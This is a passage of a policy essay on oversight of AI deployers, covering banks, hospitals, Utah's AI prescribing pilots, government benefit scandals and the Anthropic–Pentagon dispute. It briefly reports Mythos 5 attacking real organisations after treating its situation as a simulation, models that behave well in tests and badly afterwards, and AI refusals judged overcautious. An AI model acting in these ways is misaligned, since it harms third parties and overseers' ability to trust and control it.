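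In a survey on AI from the same year, the Bank of England and the FCA heard from 118 British financial firms, 75% of which were already using it. Some 84% said that they had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but only 34% said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. Many firms therefore had someone accountable for AI that the firm did not fully understand, and they often gave outside suppliers as the reason for the gap in understanding. The firms were describing themselves, so the true position may have been worse. The survey also dates from 2024, when agents were still rare.

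The OCC could improve this evidence without identifying any bank. It already publishes totals for technology ratings and could do the same for AI. For example, it could report how many of the payments agents it examined had a stop that staff had tested in the past year. Until supervisors publish figures like these, the evidence shows at most that banks have better arrangements on paper than most deployers.

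### Many banks, the same few models

Even perfect supervision of each bank would miss the risk that many banks have serious AI failures at the same time. Suppose 100 banks use 100 unrelated models, each with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one bank a year has a serious failure, and the chance that ten or more do in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 banks instead use one model with the same 1% chance of failure, the average is still one bank a year, but the failures come together, affecting all 100 banks about once a century.

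Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases. Even excellent validators would find no difference, because the danger depends on which models the other 99 banks have bought. A bank that knew this could reduce the danger only slightly by choosing a less popular model, and that model might be worse.

Real banks fall between these extremes, since they use the same model for different tasks with different controls. But their choices are narrowing. In the British survey, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those firms named. In the United States, thousands of small banks may come to depend on three developers, because FIS, Fiserv and Jack Henry have each picked one.

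In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. This was a mild case, because the models had not malfunctioned and customers could turn to an older version of Claude or to a competitor. A bank with a good plan for replacing its model would have coped. But if hundreds of banks plan to switch to the same competitor, that company may not have enough computing power for all of them on the same night.

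Agents can also make the same decision at the same time. If many banks' models respond to the same news by selling the same bonds, the price falls, which may trigger more selling, even though each sale could be sensible for the bank that made it. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, warned in 2024 about this kind of correlation and about dependence on a few suppliers. In October 2025 it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring such risks. The Board can recommend measures but can't impose them on banks or developers.

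Some supervisors can also oversee the companies that supply banks. The European Union oversees technology companies that are critical to finance, and in November 2025 its supervisors named 19 of them, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Britain has a similar regime for suppliers that its Treasury designates. American agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. This power covers a firm like FIS but may not cover the developer whose model FIS uses. Extending such powers to developers would combine supervision of deployers and developers, since examiners would examine Anthropic or OpenAI because of how banks use their models.

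A simpler option, which needs no new powers over developers, is for supervisors to ask every large bank which model each important agent runs on and what would replace it, then add up the answers. They could then run a joint exercise in which all the banks work for a day without the most popular model, to test whether the substitutes could handle the work.

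## Hospitals and public agencies: do deployers check what they use?

Bank examiners can ask a bank how it tested its payments agent. American hospitals face no comparable routine inspection of their AI, so patients depend heavily on each hospital's own checks. Supporters of deployer oversight assume that institutions can and will check what they use, and that assumption is probably the weakest part of their case.

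### Epic's sepsis alarm

The best-documented hospital example is the sepsis tool mentioned earlier, which Epic supplies with its patient records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the tool regularly updates each patient's risk score so staff can start treatment early. Epic released the first version in 2018. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

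They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the tool scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so a coin toss would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. With the alert level set within Epic's recommended range, they found the miss rate of two thirds given earlier, yet the tool still raised an alert in 18% of all stays. An alarm is meant to help patients whose doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and the tool flagged only 183 such patients among the 2,552.

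AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on Epic's figure or another hospital's.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the critics' complaints. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. This time Epic's figures were about right. It had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the model scored 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site.

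The sites still differed a good deal. The researchers set each site's alert level so that the tool would catch 60% of the cases it scored.

| Health system | AUC | Alert level needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients excluded for lack of an early blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
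| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column also matters because the tool can't reliably score a patient in the first hour without a blood count. Of every 100 sepsis patients at Michigan, about 30 developed sepsis before they had a usable score. The tool caught 60% of the other 70, or about 42.

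Epic's customers have been slow to act on this kind of evidence. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, though it may work tolerably well at some of them. By then 731 hospitals used the second version, although Wong and colleagues knew of no published outside validation of it across several health systems. Their own study was not designed to show whether the tool saves lives.

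Careful checking can also show that a tool is worth using. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the ordinary group, while in the AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Most hospitals have much weaker evidence about the software they use.

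### Which hospitals test

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals each year about their software. Among hospitals using predictive AI (tools that produce a risk score or forecast), the share that had tested all or most of these tools for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that had tested all or most of them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients, rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% of these hospitals monitored all or most of their tools after introducing them.

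These averages hide large differences between hospitals. The table gives the 2024 shares that had checked all or most of their predictive tools.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Epic customers | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records suppliers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

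Healthcare Dive reported that, in the 2023 figures, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test the AI they use. Hospitals that test less therefore often have less money to fix mistakes.

Even the better figures may be unreliable, because hospitals were describing themselves, about half of those asked did not reply, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a year of careful work to a few hours' work. In 2024, 15% of the hospitals using these tools said they didn't know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy.

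Hospitals have since started using generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The study doesn't cover testing. A draft note is harder to test than a sepsis score, because nobody records a correct version to compare it with. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of note-drafting tools and found that notes could be good on average while still containing serious errors and taking staff a lot of work to check.

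A small hospital can do more checking than these figures suggest. Suppose its sepsis tool is supposed to catch 60% of cases, and a nurse looks up the scores of the last 100 patients who had sepsis. If the tool works as claimed, it would usually have caught between 50 and 70 of them. If it had caught only 33, as the first version of Epic's tool would have at Michigan, the hospital would know that something was wrong. This check takes a few days and doesn't require a statistician, but someone has to request it.

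The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, could ask them whether they check the AI tools they use. In September 2025 it published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal governance for AI, check tools for risk and bias in their own setting, monitor them afterwards, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. If the Commission made even the 100-patient check a condition of accreditation, independent hospitals would have a much stronger reason to do it.

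### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a more formal way to decide how much checking an AI system needs. Since October 2026, it has allowed a company called Nolla Health to use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and can't treat severe acne.

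Nolla can't easily pass the risk to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. But the state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needed federal permission first.

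A flawless first stage of 100 patients would show only that the system's error rate is probably below 3%, by the earlier rule for perfect runs. That may be acceptable for acne cream, since a patient can stop using it, but not for blood thinners. Utah's office similarly explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to undo.

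Another pilot has stricter thresholds. Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If physicians disagreed with 3% of the AI's decisions, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first test. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then the prescriptions in that test would already have gone to pharmacies.

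The oldest pilot is run by a company called Doctronic. In its first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals the AI recommended, and the first or a second reviewer found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and reviewers thought almost a third of those refusals were too cautious. One of the founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier results will have come from a different system than the one in use.

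The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The state has started an independent review. It has also tightened the rule for moving to the second stage. The rule originally required 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each of the 191 drugs on Doctronic's list. It now requires 250 for each group of drugs.

Utah's medical licensing board was among the bodies best placed to check the Doctronic pilot, but its head told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, replying that physicians were still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP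 Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It has since set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that this kind of design makes human review occasional rather than continuous. That is true, and it is the purpose of the pilots, since having a physician read every prescription would save little time. Utah at least sets a standard in advance, publishes the agreements and can stop a company from advancing. Few of the hospitals in the survey probably did as much before they turned on a sepsis alarm.

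### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Hospitals mostly fail to look for problems in the systems they use. Two governments did worse and kept using systems after their own lawyers had found the problem. Neither case involved a frontier model.

Australia used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, often by checking with employers. The new system sent up to 20,000 letters a week. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

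Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She had correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the averaging made it look as if she had hidden A$13,000. She had to find old payslips to disprove this.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled against debts calculated this way, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft opinion, but the department never had the opinion finalised. The scheme ended only after the government's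 most senior legal adviser on such questions found against it in 2019.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole benefit back because of a small error, so families could owe tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications staff should examine, and a foreign nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The staff were not told why the model had picked an application.

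In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. That year one of the authority's legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021, and officials have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

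Much of the damage in the Dutch scandal came from the harsh repayment rule rather than the model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until 2019. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, so testing it for errors would not have helped. Both cases are therefore good evidence that the institution using a system needs oversight. But they don't support leaving that oversight to the institution itself, because in each case somebody inside understood the problem and had no power to stop the system.

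### American federal rules

The White House budget office issued the main rules for civilian agencies' use of AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions similar to those in which it will be used and write an impact assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, keep suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and were supposed to stop using any system that didn't meet the requirements.

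Robodebt would have been high-impact under this definition. An impact assessment might have revealed the legal doubts, and individual appeals would have helped some people. But each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its own chief AI officer can waive requirements. The officer must report waivers to the budget office, which provides some protection, but a determined department could probably still have deployed Robodebt.

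There is little independent evidence on whether agencies comply. They must publish inventories of how they use AI. In the first version of the 2024 inventory, they listed more than 1,700 uses and said 227 of them could affect rights or safety. The accuracy of these inventories depends on how well agencies know their own systems. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15.

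New York City's results are more discouraging. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit for bias. Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so many of the others may have concluded that it doesn't. The city found one possible violation among 32 companies, but when the state comptroller's auditors later reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17.

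### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Most of these rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people are not very good at this.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

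The same year, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised that by about 3 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on recovered only about 2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. This casts doubt on the popular idea that explanations will let people spot bad advice.

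These experiments give people wrong advice far more often than a good system would, but rarer errors may be even harder to catch. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, as airport screeners search bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Reviewers also overrule good advice. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and its reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors but spoils a share *f* of the right answers, the change in accuracy is:

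*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a hypothetical agency's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors removes 200. If she also wrongly reverses 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 285, so the agency ends up with 585 errors instead of 500. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

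So an agency should send reviewers the cases where they are likely to know more than the system, such as those with conflicting records or a fact that isn't in the file. If the reviewer in the example saw only 1,000 doubtful decisions, including 300 of the errors, then with the same skill she would correct 120 errors and wrongly change 21 correct decisions, for a net gain of 99.

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer also helps. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. They also take longer, which is a drawback for an organisation that bought the software to save time. A method that takes less time is to plant known errors among the real cases, as airport security does with images of weapons, and tell reviewers which ones they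 missed. This keeps errors from becoming too rare to notice and lets the organisation measure how many its reviewers catch.

Reviewers can get worse as they rely on AI. A Polish study covered 19 experienced doctors whose clinics began using AI for some colonoscopies. Afterwards, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch AI's mistakes should make sure they still practise without it.

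### What a signature is worth

Some critics argue that a human reviewer can make matters worse by taking the blame for a system she doesn't control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that these policies give officials an excuse to adopt flawed systems. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

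Utah's pilots are a good test of this objection because, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every prescription goes out under a physician's licence. In the final stage, the physician will not have read most of them. If she samples 500 of 10,000 prescriptions, and 1% of the 10,000 are wrong, her sample will contain about five of the 100 mistakes.

Her signature still has some value because it gives a harmed patient somebody to complain about. The state also requires the company to carry insurance or cover claims itself, so she isn't the only one who pays. Because she could lose her licence, she may insist on better safeguards before she agrees to the job. But none of this lets her stop or reverse a decision, and she doesn't provide a second check on 95% of the prescriptions.

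A supervisor could measure how much control she has by having someone plant 50 unsuitable prescriptions among those she reviews. If she catches 20, her review stops 40% of the mistakes in the prescriptions she reads and almost none in those she doesn't. The company should be responsible for the mistakes that get through, since it decides how many prescriptions she reads and how long she has for each.

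## Defence: who has the final say over military use

Utah publishes its agreements with the companies whose AI issues prescriptions, but armed forces rarely publish anything comparable. The White House rules for civilian agencies don't cover national security systems. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the American military's contracts with AI developers, which The Intercept had to sue to get. Governments are also unusual deployers because they write the laws they have to follow and employ most of the people who check whether they do.

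### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump set the current American policy on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", buy from a variety of suppliers and test the systems they adopt. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for keeping their use within the law. In May the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies for use on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

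The memorandum's most disputed rule requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. There is good reason for this rule, because an army could not plan an operation around a model that might suddenly become unavailable. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in a single evening, in response to the Commerce Department's letter.

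The rule is less clear about contracts. A clause that forbids a certain use doesn't disable the system, but an agency could argue that a company enforcing the clause would "prevent use of" the system. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as covering companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report these to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

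Trump also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes Trump's memorandum as part of a more careful approach than the administration took in 2025. Outsiders can't fully settle this disagreement because some of the details belong in a classified annex.

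Accountability through the chain of command works best against mistakes and misconduct in the lower ranks. If a captain uses a surveillance tool to follow her former husband, her colonel can punish her. It works badly when an improper order comes from the top, since everyone who could punish the offender reports to him.

### Directive 3000.09 and its replacement

Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no new version had been made public by early December, so the January 2023 version appears to remain in force. Congress has required the department to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change, so legislators may hear of a new directive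 before the public does.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding, before launch, where a drone may search, for how long and for what kind of vehicle.

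Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They look for evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions and is unlikely to attack outside the limits its operators set. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences that protect a ship from incoming missiles, where a crew may have only seconds to react.

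Trump told Hegseth that the new directive must respect the chain of command, be consistent with the rest of the memorandum and be reviewed every year. He did not say whether it should keep the senior approvals or the standard of human judgement. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask about testing and human judgement. Gallego worried that a hurried revision could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026).

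A new directive could also close a gap in the current definition of an autonomous weapon, which excludes a model that recommends 240 buildings to bomb if an officer approves each strike. If she has eight hours to check them all, she can spend two minutes on each, and the experiments on doctors who received wrong advice from software give little reason to expect her to catch most of the model's mistakes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

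### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon about limits on military use for months before the memorandum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

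In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

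On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

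Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later abandoned that argument because Anthropic had no access to the models once the Pentagon was running them. The company couldn't alter them, shut them down or read what users typed. One safeguard gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. It therefore had no technical way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract.

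The government's remaining security argument was that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. The concern has some basis, since a model can behave well in tests and badly afterwards. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

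### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions that month and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its legal authority. She also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears, because it had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and was still discussing how to use the company's Mythos model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

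The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law, passed in 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

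Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that it involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

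Much of the legal disagreement was about the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that manipulation didn't require bad intent, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk simply for being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern, though CCIA is a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court.

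Henderson's reading seems closer to the usual meaning of "supply chain risk". Either a hidden fault or an openly stated contract term may leave an officer without a tool, but she can plan around the contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the D.C. ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in place, although Lin ruled against the much broader bans that Trump and Hegseth announced in February.

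### Who should decide

The government's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He may have been right, but nobody had elected him to decide. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

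Contract limits can also be impractical in an emergency. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack can't wait for an executive's approval, and with eight suppliers, she might also have to remember eight sets of rules. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

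Anthropic's best argument is that it knows Claude's weaknesses better than its customers do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Incidents that Anthropic discovered in July give his claim some support. Its Mythos 5 model attacked real organisations, partly because it too readily treated its situation as a simulation. A weapon with the same tendency could kill people because it treated them as simulated.

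Surveillance raises a different problem, because "lawful" may cover uses that legislators never considered. American agencies can buy some personal data, such as phone locations, without a warrant. When analysts had to go through such data by hand, the amount of work involved protected most people. AI could combine the records of millions of Americans with little human work, and Amodei argued that existing law was not written for this. The government can fairly reply that changing the law is a job for Congress, but until Congress acts, an "all lawful uses" clause lets the agency that wants the data decide whether to use AI this way.

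These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for letting a company refuse to sell its model for a certain use is much stronger than the case for letting it control the model after the sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have respected both the company's objections and the government's authority. Former national security officials argued similarly, in a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that the government may prefer another product but may not punish a company for its beliefs. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

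A supplier's refusal may not prevent the use it objects to. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline. As of September, officials expected to move all their classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One company's refusal can delay a use by a few months, but a law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself.

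### Who can see secret use, and who can stop it

Military secrecy prevents oversight by most of the kinds of outsiders who check a bank or hospital, such as customers and journalists. The table lists the main remaining checks in the United States and includes the supplier for comparison.

| Check | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and reports | Funding, if Congress passes a law |
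| Inspector general | Most of the department's records | Nothing directly, but can report to the secretary and Congress |
| Judges | Evidence in cases that somebody brings | Unlawful conduct, usually after it has begun |
| Weapons reviewers | Designs, test results and intended uses | Development or fielding, unless a superior grants a waiver |
| Commanders | Their own operations | A strike, or a system's use in their unit |
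| Supplier of a model like Claude Gov | Almost nothing after delivery | The sale of the next version |

Congress has the strongest formal powers. It requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and it can refuse to fund a programme. But it depends on the department for information. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, the law required him to explain the decision to certain committees, but his letters didn't describe what milder measures he had considered. Individual senators can't compel replies to their questions. Gallego asked six about the new weapons directive, including how it would prevent friendly fire, and requested answers by 26 June, according to the Office of Senator Gallego.

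Hegseth announced in September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together, and officials want it to begin operating by October 2027. They plan to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. If Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Legislators could still withhold money, but the command would already be taking shape by then, which may make it harder to stop.

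The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate programmes that outsiders don't know about, but the defence secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies, so whoever holds the job knows a critical report could get them dismissed.

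Judges can order the government to stop, as Lin did, but only if somebody sues. Anthropic knew what had happened to it because Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media, but people under secret surveillance usually don't know that they are being watched. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

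Military lawyers review new weapons before the Pentagon buys them. They consider whether a weapon is lawful for its intended use, for example whether soldiers can aim it at military targets without hitting civilians indiscriminately. This review suits a missile better than a language model, because a missile does much the same thing throughout its life. An analyst who begins by using a language model to summarise reports can later ask it to suggest targets, and people may not recognise it as a new weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive to particular systems.

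Commanders are the only people in the table who can reliably act before a strike, but they may not have enough time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The battery's crew had the authority to hold fire but very little time or information with which to question the system. They trusted it and fired, killing both airmen.

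The Pentagon could strengthen these checks without revealing secrets by publishing how many weapons its senior officials reviewed each year, how many they rejected and how many received waivers. If it reported 40 reviews, no rejections and 25 waivers, for example, Congress could ask why no weapons were rejected and why so many received waivers.

### Britain's approach

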